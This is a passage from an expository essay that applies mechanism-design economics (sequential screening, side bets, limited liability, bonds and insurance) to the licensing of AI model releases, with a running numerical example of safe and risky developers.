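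The regulator can reduce this rent by raising the ordinary developer's refund to 1.25 and the fee to about 1.39. A promising developer rarely expects to withdraw, so the larger refund is worth less to it than to an ordinary developer, and its rent falls to about 0.63. But ordinary developers now withdraw models that would earn between 1 and 1.25, even though those models would earn more than the harm they cause. This is the best compromise for a regulator that wants revenue if one developer in five is promising, but if half are, such a regulator would shut out ordinary models.

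In Courty and Li's other case, a *mean-preserving spread*, both types have the same average value but H's values are more spread out, as in the ticket example. A refund protects the buyer against low values, so it is worth more to H. Without a refund, the contract is worth the same to both types and R(k) is zero. Removing L's refund cost the airline nothing, because leisure travellers always valued the trip above the cost of the seat. If some of their values could fall below 1, travellers with such low values would still fly once they had paid. Courty and Li show that a seller with low costs may accept this waste to reduce H's rent, while one with high costs may instead set L's refund above cost.

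A regulator should not copy the low-cost solution without considering its effect on safety. Applied to licences, it would let some developers release models that do more harm than they earn, so that the regulator can collect more from other developers. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) describes a case in which buyers who expect higher values are also more uncertain about them, relative to their size. The seller then does best with a single non-refundable price.

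The regulator can't remove the rent with a side bet, because a side bet must depend on an outcome the regulator can see, and here only the developer sees what the tests imply for its profits. Payments can depend on whether the developer withdraws, but a larger payment for withdrawing also makes it withdraw more often. In the example above, raising the refund to make it a better bet against promising developers led ordinary ones to give up useful models.

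Signing early still has an advantage, because a regulator that signs before the developer has learned much has little private knowledge to pay for, even if the tests later reveal a great deal. Courty and Li (2000) find that the best contract depends on how informative the early knowledge is about later values, and not on uncertainty that affects every buyer. If a developer's first look at its model barely predicts the test results, G is nearly the same for both types and R(k) is close to zero. With side bets, by contrast, the stakes are large when beliefs are similar.

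### Tests that the regulator designs

Courty and Li take the buyer's learning as given. A seller who can control what the buyer learns may be able to take the whole surplus, even though the buyer's early and later information are both private. Krähmer (2018), in *Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design With Information Disclosure*, proposes that the seller secretly choose among several versions of a test. The buyer sees the result but not the version, and the seller can use the version to check the buyer's report.

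An earlier draft, *Information disclosure and monopolistic screening* (Krähmer, 2017), has a worked example in which the tests are called product samples. A buyer values each unit of a product at either 100 or 200 but does not know which. Given the seller's costs, it is efficient to sell one unit to a low-value buyer and two to a high-value one. The samples are numbered, and the seller secretly picks one for the buyer to try. The buyer then experiences a number, which is the sample's number if the buyer's value is low and one higher if it is high. A buyer who experiences a 10 therefore either has a low value and tried sample 10, or has a high value and tried sample 9.

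The buyer reports the experience, and the contract compares it with the sample's true number.

| Reported number minus sample number | Units | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 400 |
| Anything else | 0 | A large penalty |

An honest buyer pays exactly what the units are worth and never pays the penalty. Suppose a buyer who experienced a 10 reports a 9. If the seller used sample 9, the buyer gets a unit worth 200 for 100. If the seller used sample 10, the difference is −1, which no honest report could produce, and the buyer pays the penalty. If the two samples are equally likely, any penalty above 100 makes the lie unprofitable. If the buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that the seller used sample 10, the penalty has to exceed 9,900.

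The example uses infinitely many samples, but Krähmer also gives a version with a finite number. For a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to license a release, three samples are enough.

The buyer's early beliefs do not matter in this example because they affect only how likely a high value is, and the test settles the value. Krähmer calls this *full informational control* and proves that the seller can then always take the whole surplus. Under *partial informational control*, the buyer's early knowledge also affects the value directly. For example, a house may be worth more to a buyer with friends nearby, however thoroughly the seller describes it. Taking the whole surplus for any pattern of values then requires convex independence. The report and the version together reveal the same fact that a public signal would, so the seller can attach a side bet to that fact.

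If convex independence fails, then for some values no test design extracts everything, even if the test depends on what buyers say about themselves. Krähmer finds an exception when the test also responds to a buyer's true early type. Suppose each buyer cares about only one feature of a product and privately knows which. The seller asks which feature it is and provides information only about that feature. A buyer who names the wrong one learns nothing useful and cannot tell which later reports would avoid the penalty.

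The assumption that only the seller can provide this information fits AI developers poorly, because a developer can run its own model on any test it likes and may work out the answer without the regulator. The method is more plausible for tests based on knowledge that only a government holds, such as classified information about weapons. The developer would run a sealed test at its own site and report a score that it could not interpret without knowing which version of the test it had run.

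A court would also need to be able to verify which version the regulator used. If it can't, Krähmer has the designer report the version and makes both sides pay a third party when their reports conflict. With several participants, nobody needs to know the version. In Krähmer's example, a randomly chosen salesman describes a product to two buyers in modest or exaggerated language. A buyer who hears an exaggerated description expects the other buyer to have heard one too, so a false report is likely to conflict with the other buyer's.

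The penalty in the product-sample example also works only if buyers cannot leave. Honest buyers never regret taking part, so a right to leave would not change their behaviour. But the penalty would not deter liars if they could leave instead of paying it.

### Charging for tests one stage at a time

A seller who controls learning can also spread it over several stages and charge for each. *Dynamic Pricing of Information* (Chen, Ishida and Suen, 2025) studies a seller of data whose buyers already hold different beliefs. Unlike Krähmer's buyers, they can leave at any stage, and the seller never pays them. Selling in stages helps because buyers with different beliefs expect to pay different amounts under the same price list.

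In their example, a buyer earns $100 by choosing the action that suits the state of the world, say a good or bad market. An optimistic buyer puts the chance of a good market at 75%, and a pessimistic one at 30%. Without further information, the optimist would expect to choose correctly 75% of the time and the pessimist 70%, so a perfect test is worth $25 to the optimist and $30 to the pessimist. If both kinds of buyer are equally common, the test's seller can earn at most $27.50 on average.

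When the seller has to sell each test in one piece, its best menu earns $26.11. The pessimist pays $30 for a perfect test, and the optimist pays $22.22 for a flawed one that classifies a bad market as good a ninth of the time. The seller adds the flaw to stop the pessimist from choosing the cheaper test.

In the two-stage version of the optimist's plan, the first test costs $14.96. If the result is bad, a conclusive second test costs another $16.34. An optimist expects to need the second test about 58% of the time and to pay $24.39 in total, while a pessimist would expect to need it about 82% of the time and to pay roughly $28.30. Because the plan is more expensive for the pessimist, the seller can make it much more accurate. The error rate in a bad market falls from 11% to about 2%, and average revenue rises to $27.20.

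Chen and colleagues prove that adding a stage always raises revenue until the seller takes the whole surplus. In the best plan, the price stays the same from the second stage onward while the tests become more informative. But if the two beliefs are too close together, the seller can't take the whole surplus with any number of stages. Because the buyer is free to leave, the seller can't charge more for the next test than it is worth, which limits the size of the bet.

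An AI regulator can charge in stages, even though it does not sell information. Suppose that in the running example, a developer earns its profit only after the limited release, and can abandon the model at that point without recovering what it has paid. For the light track, the regulator charges 72 in advance and another 80 for a review if an incident occurs. A safe developer has a 0.1 chance of an incident, so it expects to pay 80, which is its full profit. A risky developer that poses as safe has a 0.4 chance, so it expects to pay 104 and keep 16 of its 120 profit, compared with 40 under flat fees. The regulator can therefore charge 24 for the strict track instead of nothing.

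The side bet removed the whole 40, but it required a developer to pay a fine of 120 after an incident. A safe developer that is free to leave will pay at most 80 to stay. With a review fee of 120, a risky developer that lied would keep nothing, but one safe developer in ten would have an incident and abandon a useful model rather than pay the fee.

### A right to quit and be repaid

The developer in that example can leave but loses its advance payment of 72. German law lets mail-order customers return goods within 14 days for a full refund, an example Krähmer and Strausz (2011) mention in *The Benefits of Sequential Screening*. Economists use the term *ex post participation constraint* for a guarantee that nobody ends up worse off than if they had never signed. Krähmer and Strausz ask what remains of sequential screening when the party that is still learning has this guarantee.

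They find that, under standard assumptions about how values are distributed, the best contract ignores the early information and offers everyone the same terms. Their model concerns a buyer and a contractor with uncertain costs, but the argument carries over to licences that combine an advance fee with a fee on release.

1. Suppose the developer's profit turns out to equal the release fee. Releasing the model then earns it nothing, so any advance fee would leave it with a loss. The regulator therefore cannot charge advance fees.
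2. It could still pay developers in advance to accept higher release fees. But at least one contract on the menu must come with no advance payment, because otherwise the regulator could reduce all the payments by the same amount.
3. This contract must have the lowest release fee. Otherwise, the developers that choose it would switch to one with a lower fee and a payment on top.
4. Developers with the other contracts face higher release fees and release useful models less often. Yet they must keep at least as much profit as they would under the contract with the lowest fee. The regulator therefore does better by giving everyone that contract.

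Krähmer and Strausz conclude that early contracts help because a developer that is still uncertain will accept terms that are fair on average but leave it with a loss in some cases, not because early contracts make lies easier to prevent. With the refundable ticket, for example, a business traveller who cancels loses 0.75.

The result has exceptions. *The Scope of Sequential Screening with Ex-Post Participation Constraints* (Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub, 2020) identifies exactly when a single posted price is best and when a menu does better. With two early types, the best menu gives the low type the good only with some probability.

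The airline tickets are such an exception, because business travellers' values have a gap between 1 and 2, which Krähmer and Strausz's assumptions rule out. Suppose every traveller can cancel for a full refund. A single price of 2 earns the airline 1/3 per customer, as it did when the airline waited. Now suppose the airline also offers a ticket at 1.5 that is available only half the time. A business traveller expects to gain 0.25 from either ticket, so is willing to choose the guaranteed one. Leisure travellers would never pay 2, so they choose the uncertain one. The average profit rises to 3/8, still far below the 2/3 the airline earned without the right to a full refund. A regulator would find a lottery for licences hard to defend, but it could limit a release to half as many users for half the fee.

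Designing the tests does not fully restore the regulator's position either. *Information design and sequential screening with ex post participation constraint* (Heumann, 2020) studies a buyer that starts with no private information and a seller that controls everything the buyer learns. The seller could take the whole surplus if the buyer had no right to quit. But a buyer that can quit can ignore what it learns, give the answers that lead to an attractive contract, and cancel if its value turns out to be low. It gains when the value is high and loses nothing when it is low, so it keeps a rent on average.

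The seller can reduce this rent by controlling the order in which the buyer learns. In Heumann's best mechanism, the buyer learns a slowly rising lower limit on its value, and the seller keeps asking whether the value is above that limit. A buyer who wants to understate its value must answer "no" before knowing how high it is, so it can't choose a different lie for each value. The seller earns more than if the buyer had known its value from the start.

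A right to quit costs the regulator revenue, but it need not make releases more dangerous. In the licence example, suppose the regulator charges a single fee of 1, equal to the expected harm, and refunds it in full if the developer withdraws. Every developer then releases its model exactly when the profit exceeds the harm, as under the menu of two licences, but developers keep the surplus of 2/3 that the menu would have collected. If the regulator tries to recover some of that surplus by raising the fee to 2, it blocks models that would have earned more than the harm they caused.

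## Risk aversion and limits on what a developer can lose

A developer with a right to quit can limit its losses by leaving. One that has to stay may still dislike risk or be unable to pay. In the running example's side bet, a safe developer pays 120 after an incident and receives 13.33 otherwise. The bet costs the regulator nothing on average only if the developer is indifferent to risk, and it deters lies only if the developer can pay the 120.

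### A developer that dislikes risk

Economists usually assume that people dislike risk more than companies do, and Trout treats companies as typically risk-neutral. But a company may act cautiously because losses raise its borrowing costs. Garrett and Panova (2026), in *Regulating investments when both costs and need are private*, give this as a reason why electricity network regulators try not to impose losses.

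*Constant absolute risk aversion* is a common way to describe such caution. A developer with this attitude values a payoff of m at −e^(−am), where a measures its dislike of risk, and chooses the option with the highest average value. If a is 0.01, an even chance of winning or losing 100 is as bad for the developer as a certain loss of about 43.

The regulator still wants to leave both types with nothing. The bet therefore has to be worth zero to a safe developer and has to cancel the gain G that a risky developer would make by lying, which is 40. Writing K for e^(aG) − 1, the fine F and the reward R follow from:

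**e^(aF) = 1 + K(1 − pS) / (pR − pS)**

**e^(−aR) = 1 − K pS / (pR − pS)**

The fractions are the fine and reward of the risk-neutral bet, with K in place of G. The table compares the two bets for several pairs of probabilities.

| Chance of the event (safe, risky) | Fine and reward, risk-neutral | Fine and reward, a = 0.01 | Regulator's average cost per safe developer, a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
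| 0.1, 0.4 | 120 and 13.3 | 90.6 and 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 0.001, 0.004 | 13,320 and 13.3 | 510 and 17.9 | 17.4 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 360 and 40 | 169 and 67.7 | 44.0 |
| 0.1, 0.11 | 3,600 and 400 | none works | none works |

The fine is smaller because large losses hurt a cautious developer disproportionately, so it takes less money to deter a lie. But a safe developer also dislikes the bet, so the regulator has to raise the reward until the developer accepts it. In the first row, the regulator pays a safe developer an average of 0.9 × 17.9 − 0.1 × 90.6, or about 7.1. The developer is no better off, because this only compensates it for the risk, and the regulator collects about 73 from it instead of 80.

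For the rare disaster, the fine falls from 13,320 to 510, but the regulator's cost more than doubles because it almost always pays the reward and almost never collects the fine. The small fine also depends on the developer minding a loss of 510 about 32 times as much as a risk-neutral developer would, which nobody could check about a real company.

In the last row, no bet removes the whole rent. Under this kind of risk aversion, extra reward money matters less and less, so no reward can make a safe developer accept a fine above a certain size. A bet can cancel a gain of G only if e^(aG) is less than pR / pS. When the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.11, the regulator can remove at most 9.5 of the 40 in rent, and approaching that limit would take enormous rewards. As the two probabilities get closer, the rent returns gradually, without the sudden jump from zero to 40 that made the original theorem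 hard to believe.

A regulator that wants revenue may leave risky developers some rent even when it could remove it all. In the first row, removing the last unit of each risky developer's rent costs about 0.35 per safe developer, which is worthwhile if more than about 26% of models are risky. If only 10% are risky, the regulator does best with a fine of 33 and a reward of 4.5, which together remove about 12 of the 40 units of rent and cost 0.7 per safe developer. Small bets cost little because the cost of risk grows roughly with the square of the stakes.

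*Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) credits Robert's *Continuity in auction design* (1991) with showing that full extraction fails in auctions if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability. But full extraction is still possible in some cases. *An optimal auction with correlated values and risk aversion* (2005) studies buyers who each have one of two valuations and the kind of risk aversion described above. The best auction leaves them no surplus whenever the correlation between their valuations exceeds 1/3, however risk-averse they are. If high and low valuations are equally common, a correlation above 1/3 means each buyer thinks there is more than a 2/3 chance that the other has the same valuation.

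The running example is less favourable. No bet removes the whole rent if a rises above about 0.035, even with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. The difference probably arises because a buyer who understates their valuation gains only when they win the object, which happens mainly when the other buyer's valuation is low. A developer that lies gains its 40 whether or not an incident occurs, so the fine has to outweigh a gain the developer is sure of.

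Risk aversion therefore explains the absence of side bets most convincingly when beliefs are similar. Cremer told Amarante that he would not use such an auction himself and that the puzzle was to understand why. He did not think large payments were a sufficient explanation, because sellers use ordinary auctions even when correlation is high. Amarante's explanation is that payments in ordinary auctions depend only on bids, which reveal just part of what bidders know.

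### Unknown probabilities

A safe developer may not be able to estimate its chance of an incident as a single number. Suppose it knows from testing only that the chance is between 0.05 and 0.15, while a risky developer knows only that its own is between 0.3 and 0.5. Economists call the dislike of unknown probabilities *ambiguity aversion*.

Lopomo and colleagues use a strict standard, which they connect to a theory of choice under such uncertainty. An honest developer must not expect to lose, and a dishonest one must not expect to gain, under any probability in its range. The bet must then be fair at 0.15, the safe developer's worst case, and must cost a risky developer 40 on average even at 0.3, its best case. This requires a fine of 226.67 and a reward of 40. If the true probability for a safe model is 0.1, its developer gains 13.33 on average.

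Many models of ambiguity aversion assume instead that people judge every option by its worst case. A risky developer that considers lying then uses the worst-case probability of 0.5, so a fine of 97 and a reward of 17 are enough to deter it. Pessimism makes lying less attractive, just as risk aversion does. A safe developer with a true chance of 0.1 now gains only 5.7 on average.

If the ranges overlap, the strict standard rules out any bet that removes the rent. Suppose a safe developer considers anything up to 0.25 possible and a risky one anything from 0.2. At 0.22, which both consider possible, they would calculate the same average payoff from the bet, but it would have to be acceptable to one and cost the other 40. Lopomo and colleagues prove more generally that full extraction is still possible with a little ambiguity but not with a lot. If the beliefs that different types share are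 varied enough, the designer can offer only one contract, and under further conditions the best contract is a fixed payment.

Ambiguity can also help the designer. *A dynamic mechanism and surplus extraction under ambiguity* (Bose and Daripa, 2009) shows that a seller can take almost the whole surplus from ambiguity-averse bidders, even though their valuations are independent and so give the seller nothing to base bets on. The seller uses a variant of a Dutch auction, in which the price falls in steps until someone accepts it. A bidder who waits for the next price might lose the object to a rival, and an ambiguity-averse bidder gives that possibility substantial weight however small the step is. The seller can therefore use small steps to get each bidder to accept a price close to their valuation. A regulator would have trouble defending a method that profits from a company's aversion to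 ambiguity. The result also depends on how bidders revise their beliefs as the price falls.

### A developer that cannot pay

*Limited liability* caps what a developer can be made to pay after a bad outcome. Suppose the regulator can take at most 80 from a developer on the light track, in fee and fine combined, because that is all a safe model earns. To collect 80 on average from a safe developer, the regulator must charge exactly 80 whether or not an incident occurs. It cannot add a fine after an incident, so a risky developer that lies also pays 80 and again keeps a rent of 40. This holds even if a risky model always has an incident.

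A developer with a risky model earns 120 on the light track, so it could pay more after an incident. But the regulator could collect the difference only if it could see those earnings, and then it would already know the developer's type.

Now suppose each developer on the light track deposits a bond of B, which it forfeits after an incident. A safe developer loses the bond a tenth of the time, so the regulator can keep the contract fair by lowering the charge by B/9 when no incident occurs. A risky developer that lies then expects to pay 0.4 × B − 0.6 × B/9 more than a safe one, which is B/3. The general formula for its remaining rent is:

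**rent = G − B(pR − pS) / (1 − pS)**

In the running example, a bond of B reduces the rent to 40 − B/3, so the rent disappears when the bond reaches 120, the size of the original fine. For the rare disaster, the rent is about 40 − 0.003B, so a bond of 120 reduces it by only 0.36 and a bond of 1,000 by 3. But even a partial bond can improve the regulator's choices. Without a bond, a regulator that counted only revenue would keep safe models off the market whenever more than two thirds of models were risky. With a bond of 60, the rent is 20, and the regulator would do so only when more than 80% were risky.

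The formula shows that a better signal can make up for a smaller bond. *Optimal State Contingent Regulation Under Limited Liability* reaches the same conclusion for regulated firms in general. The regulator can do as well as if it knew the firm's type when the later outcome is informative enough, when the firm can bear a large enough loss, or when the two together are sufficient.

The regulator can also reduce the bond it needs by spreading the punishment over more outcomes. *On the Optimal Use of Correlated Information in Contractual Design* describes a contract, proposed by Riordan and Sappington, that gives each type a reward after one outcome and the same punishment after every other. Suppose the regulator can tell minor incidents from serious ones. A safe model has a serious incident with probability 0.01 and a risky one with probability 0.15, so a serious incident is much stronger evidence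 of risk than an incident of any kind. Yet a bond forfeited only after a serious incident has to be about 283, compared with 120 for one forfeited after any incident, because a developer that lies loses it less often. The regulator could use either bond if there were no limit on what the developer could lose.

Demougin and Garvie (1991), in *Contractual Design with Correlated Information under Limited Liability*, compare two forms of legal ceiling on an agent's losses. In their model, a principal hires an agent to produce something and later sees a signal related to the agent's private information. Under the first form, the agent's pay can fall to zero but not below, so the agent can still lose what it spent on the work. That money acts like a bond, and the ceiling matters only when the signal responds too weakly to the agent's type. Under the second form, the agent must never make a loss,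 and the ceiling matters however informative the signal is. The agent then keeps a rent and the principal cannot get the efficient result, although better signals still raise output and welfare. A regulator should therefore be careful about promising developers that an honest report will never cost them money.

An informative outcome can even be useless in a contract. In *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb study payments that reward effort and find that bad news does not help if the agent already receives nothing, because the payment cannot fall further. The same is true of an incident in the running example when the charge is already at its ceiling of 80.

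### Regulation that rules out losses

Garrett and Panova work out what a regulator should do if it guarantees that an honest firm never loses money. In their model, a grid operator invests before anyone knows whether the new lines will be needed, which may depend on whether wind farms are built nearby. The operator privately knows whether its unit cost is high or low and whether the lines have a high or low chance of being useful. The regulator sees how much the operator builds and, later, whether the lines were useful, but never sees the operator's cost.

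If the regulator knew the cost, it could simply reimburse it, and the operator would gain nothing by lying about usefulness. If losses were allowed, the regulator could add bets on usefulness and do as well as if it knew that probability. The operator would still earn a rent from its knowledge of costs, because usefulness reveals nothing about them. With both facts private and no losses allowed, the operator can earn a rent whatever its type:

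1. A low-cost operator whose lines will probably be useless can pretend to have high costs and useful lines. The regulator must pay it a rent to be honest.
2. That rent attracts a high-cost operator with probably useless lines. The honest low-cost operator builds little, so imitating it is not much more expensive for an operator with high costs. The regulator must pay this operator a rent as well.
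3. The second rent attracts a high-cost operator whose lines will probably be useful, so that operator also needs a rent. A low-cost operator with useful lines could imitate it, and must receive even more.

The regulator can weaken this cycle by having the low-cost operator build more than is efficient, which makes that operator more expensive to imitate. Suppose the four types are equally common, the unit cost is 1 or 1.2, and the lower chance of usefulness is 10%. Under Garrett and Panova's formulas, overbuilding is then optimal when the higher chance exceeds 16%, and every type earns a rent when it exceeds about 46%. In an extreme version of the model, an operator builds lines it knows are useless.

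An AI regulator that reimbursed the cost of safeguards could face the same problem, since a developer may know both what a safeguard costs and how likely it is to matter. If the regulator guaranteed the developer against losses, it might pay for monitoring that the developer considers pointless.

The guarantee still allows bets with money that the regulator would have paid out anyway. In Garrett and Panova's model, the regulator can pay rents to operators that report useful lines only if the lines prove useful, and to the others only if the lines prove useless. The same idea works in the variant of the running example where the safe model earns 20 on the strict track and no flat fees separate the types. The regulator charges 80 for the light track. For the strict track, it charges 40 if no incident occurs and pays the developer 60 if one does.

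A risky developer on the strict track pays nothing on average, never makes a loss and keeps 40, as much as it would by lying. A safe developer would expect to pay 30 for a track worth 20 to it, so it chooses the light one. This assumes that it could pay the 40, which is more than its model would earn on the strict track. But a developer on the strict track would now be 100 better off if an incident occurred, so a regulator should use such a contract only if developers cannot bring about incidents.

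### Capped losses and noisy tests

A ceiling on losses also affects which models developers submit for testing. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that launches a new feature if it does well in an online experiment. Harmful features sometimes pass because of random error. An engineer who knows more about the feature than the company does decides whether to run the experiment. The company can pay the engineer a bonus for a launch and a share of the feature's long-run value, but it can charge the engineer only a limited amount if the feature proves harmful.

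For example, suppose the engineer receives 10% of the value and can lose at most 5. Once launched, a feature is equally likely to gain the company 100 or cost it 200. The company expects to lose 50 on it, but the engineer expects to gain 2.5. Without that limit, the engineer would expect to lose 5, so would not propose the feature.

Liu and colleagues show that the problem arises when experiments can make errors and there is also a ceiling on the engineer's losses. Without a ceiling, the company can give the engineer a share of the value equal to the engineer's share of the experiment's cost, and the engineer then experiments exactly when it is worthwhile. The same contract works with a ceiling if the experiment makes no errors, because harmful features never launch. With both errors and a ceiling, the result depends on how high the ceiling is. If the feature's publicly known prospects already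 justify an experiment, a share alone still works as long as the engineer can lose enough. With a lower ceiling, the company must also pay a launch bonus, and below a certain level no contract of this form makes the engineer choose correctly.

If the company knows almost nothing about what the engineer might know, then under any finite ceiling, no contract of this form guarantees the company a positive fraction of what it could earn with the engineer's information. The company can get such a guarantee only for sufficiently valuable experiments, and the best contract then combines a bonus with a share.

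In a safety test for AI models, the developer's profit from releasing the model plays the same role as the engineer's launch bonus. The regulator does not choose that profit, and it may be far larger than any bonus a company would pay an engineer. If dangerous models sometimes pass and a developer loses little by failing, it has a reason to try even when it suspects its model is dangerous. Singh and colleagues' licensing scheme addresses this with an entry fee, which the developer pays up front and which makes every attempt expensive.

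### Bonds, insurance and state indemnity

A bond is the most direct remedy for limited liability, because the regulator holds the money before anything goes wrong. The main drawback is that the developer cannot use the money in the meantime. Suppose the developer could earn 5 percentage points a year more on it than the regulator pays in interest. A bond of 120 for a three-month trial then costs the developer 1.5, but a bond of 13,320 for the rare disaster costs 666 a year, more than eight times the profit of a safe model. Bonds are therefore practical for bets on frequent incidents but not on disasters. They also favour rich developers, since a small company with a safe model might have to stay out of the market because it cannot raise the deposit.

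Compulsory insurance replaces the deposit with a premium, and the insurer's capital guarantees payment. In a 2025 study, Trout examines when insurers prevent more harm than they cause by making their clients less careful, compared with liability and market pressure alone. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks but reports that it did not fund the study.

Trout first looks for reasons why companies take too little care without insurance, then asks whether insurers have the means and motive to correct the problem. Trout finds many such reasons among AI developers. They may be *judgment-proof*, meaning too poor to pay for the harm they could cause. They compete for market share, tend to be overconfident, and spend too little on safety research because rivals share the benefits. Some may also expect a government bailout, which would limit their losses just as bankruptcy does.

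According to Trout, insurance helps most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, because companies face little market penalty for them. It helps much less with ordinary product faults, which already drive customers away. Some insurers have enforced safety codes, inspected clients and paid for safety research, but others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to avoid liability through superficial compliance and hiding information.

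Trout therefore opposes a broad insurance requirement that any policy can satisfy. Trout prefers a specialised insurer that would cover only the few major developers and have no competitors to undercut. Trout would also ban pure captives, insurers owned by the single company they insure. A captive's losses fall on its owner, so it adds no outside money or independent judgement. Trout expects that no suitable insurer would appear without government intervention.

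The study makes a good case that insurance could improve care, but a side bet works only if lying costs a risky developer more than honesty. Suppose the government indemnifies the developer for every loss above 60 in the running example. It can then pay the fine's intended recipients in full, but the developer has only 60 at stake and a liar keeps a rent of 20. The government could charge a fee for its cover, as in Trout's earlier plan for disaster insurance, but the fee would restore the missing incentive only if it were higher for risky models. To set such a fee, the government would need to know which models are risky.

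### Whether the insurer knows any more

An insurer has the same problem. Suppose it covers the whole fine of 120. The fair premium is 12 for a safe model and 48 for a risky one. If the insurer can tell them apart, a risky developer that lies to the regulator pays a premium of 48 and expects a reward of 8. It loses 40 on average, as it would without insurance, and neither type has to pay the 120 itself. An informed insurer would therefore solve the problem of limited liability.

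If the insurer cannot tell risky models from safe ones and charges everyone 12, the liar loses only 4 on the bet and keeps a rent of 36. If the insurer's inspections identify a risky model with probability q, the rent is 36 × (1 − q), so an insurer that catches half of the liars leaves a rent of 18.

The uninformed insurer could not keep charging 12 for long. If a third of models are risky and all developers take the light track, the average chance of an incident is 0.2 and the insurer needs a premium of 24 to break even. A safe developer would then pay 24 for cover worth 12 to it. Since the regulator's fee already takes its whole profit, it would leave the market, and only risky developers would remain.

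Insurers usually respond to hidden information with deductibles, the part of a loss that the client pays. A developer that knows its model is safe will accept a large deductible for a lower premium. If the deductible is D and the premium for the rest of the loss is fair for a safe model, a developer that lies about a risky model earns a rent of 36 − 0.3D. This rent reaches zero only when D is 120 and the insurer covers nothing. The deductible is itself a side bet, and a developer that could not pay the regulator's fine cannot pay the deductible either.

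Insurance therefore helps only if the insurer learns things the regulator does not. It may well do so, because it loses money when it misjudges a model and can refuse to cover a developer that will not allow inspections. An insurer owned jointly by the developers might know even more, since its members understand the technology and would pay for each other's accidents. But they are also competitors with secrets to protect, and they all want to convince the regulator that their models are safe. If an independent insurer does learn which models are risky, anyone who sees its premiums can infer which they are, and the regulator no longer needs the side bet to find out.

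## When the regulator does not know the developer's beliefs exactly

A bond or an insurer can ensure that a developer pays its fine, but the regulator still has to set the fine and the reward. It calculates both from the probabilities that developers assign to an incident, and the side bet in the running example assumes that the regulator knows these probabilities exactly. With the fine of 120 and the reward of 13.33, a safe developer that puts the chance of an incident at 0.12 instead of 0.1 expects to pay 14.40 in fines and receive 11.73 in rewards, for a net loss of 2.67. The light track's fee already takes its whole profit, so the developer does not take part.

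### How much an error costs

An error in the other direction weakens the deterrent. If a risky developer puts its chance at 0.38 and the regulator assumed 0.4, lying costs the developer only 37.33 on the bet, so it gains 2.67 by passing its model off as safe. In both cases, the error costs the difference in probability times the sum of the fine and the reward.

The regulator can leave a margin by making the bet fair at 0.12 while still deterring a risky developer at 0.4. The fine then becomes 125.71 and the reward 17.14. A safe developer at 0.12 now stays, and one at 0.1 gains 2.86 on average. This cost is modest only because the two beliefs are far apart. If the risky developer's chance were 0.11, it would profit from a bet of any size that is fair at 0.12.

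For rare disasters, the regulator is unlikely to know the probabilities well enough. Suppose the disaster has probability 0.001 with a safe model and 0.004 with a risky one. A safe developer that believes its probability is 0.0012 again expects to lose 2.67, but few people could estimate such a probability to within 20%. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, cite a survey on the extreme risks of AI in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100. A safe developer that believed the probability was 0.01, ten times the regulator's figure, would expect to lose 120 on the bet.

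### Same belief, different profits

Even if the regulator knew every developer's belief exactly, it could not remove all rents without driving some safe developers away if developers with the same belief earn different amounts. Suppose some safe models earn only 60 on the light track because they have fewer customers, and their developers also put the chance of an incident at 0.1. Both kinds of safe developer then expect to pay the same amount, whatever the regulator charges with or without an incident. If that amount is 80, the developer earning 60 leaves. If it is 60, the developer earning 80 keeps a rent of 20. A larger bet does not separate them, because any bet that is fair to one is also fair to the other.

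Neeman concluded that full extraction requires beliefs to determine preferences, so that knowing what a developer expects to happen is enough to work out what the licence is worth to it. Earlier models met this requirement almost automatically, because each type had its own belief and its own valuation. But an outsider is uncertain about both the developer's beliefs and its valuation, and a side bet reveals only the beliefs.

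The bet still removes the rent that comes from knowing the risk. If the regulator charges 60 for the light track, a risky developer would gain 60 by lying, and a fine of 180 with a reward of 20 removes that gain. Every model is then on the right track, and the regulator loses only the 20 that some safe developers keep. A regulator that cared only about revenue would instead charge 80 whenever more than three quarters of safe developers could pay it, which would keep the other safe models off the market. A more serious problem for a safety regulator arises when two developers expect incidents equally often but belong on different tracks, because no bet on incidents can separate them.

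In Neeman's example, two people decide whether to pay for a project that could benefit both. It is worth either 0 or 1 to each of them and costs between 2/3 and 1, so they should build it if at least one of them values it at 1. If their values are unrelated, each is tempted to hide a high value and let the other pay, and no scheme gets the project built every time it should be. Side bets solve this problem completely when the two people's values are correlated.

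Neeman then adds a third type, which does not value the project but holds the same beliefs as people who do. When both people reveal the belief that goes with a high value, each one's actual value is independent of the other's, so the bets can't separate people who value the project from people who don't, and the temptation to free-ride returns. With two people, the loss is small if the third type is rare, but the probability that the group provides the good falls towards zero as more people join.

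### A dispute about what is typical

Cremer and McLean's theorem troubled economists mainly because it seemed to apply almost always. Economists then disputed whether it does. Heifetz and Neeman (2006) argued in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* that full extraction is almost never possible.

Cremer and McLean fixed the number of types in advance, so the possible models form a finite-dimensional space in which those that rule out full extraction have zero volume. Heifetz and Neeman objected that nothing limits the number of types a realistic model might need. They also argued that a designer who could hold either of two models could hold a mixture of them. Suppose a regulator is 99% sure that all safe AI models earn 80, but gives a 1% chance to a world in which some earn 60 and their developers hold the same beliefs as the others. Full extraction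 is impossible in this combined model because, in the 1% case, the regulator cannot separate the developers whose safe AI models earn 60 from those whose models earn 80.

In general, beliefs determine preferences in a mixture only if they do so in both of its parts. The models that allow full extraction therefore lie within a set that resembles one edge of a triangle, because mixing in any point off the edge gives a point off the edge. Heifetz and Neeman also proved that these models are "shy", a term that extends the idea of zero volume to spaces with infinitely many dimensions, where ordinary volume does not exist.

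Barelli (2009), in *On the genericity of full surplus extraction in mechanism design*, replied that the two results are not comparable because Cremer and McLean had not allowed mixtures. Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, dropped the fixed number of types and reached the opposite conclusion from Heifetz and Neeman, but they used a different, topological notion of "typical". Under this notion, a property is typical if it holds at every point shared by some countable collection of open, dense sets. A set is open if each of its points has a small neighbourhood that also belongs to the set, and dense if it comes arbitrarily close to every point.

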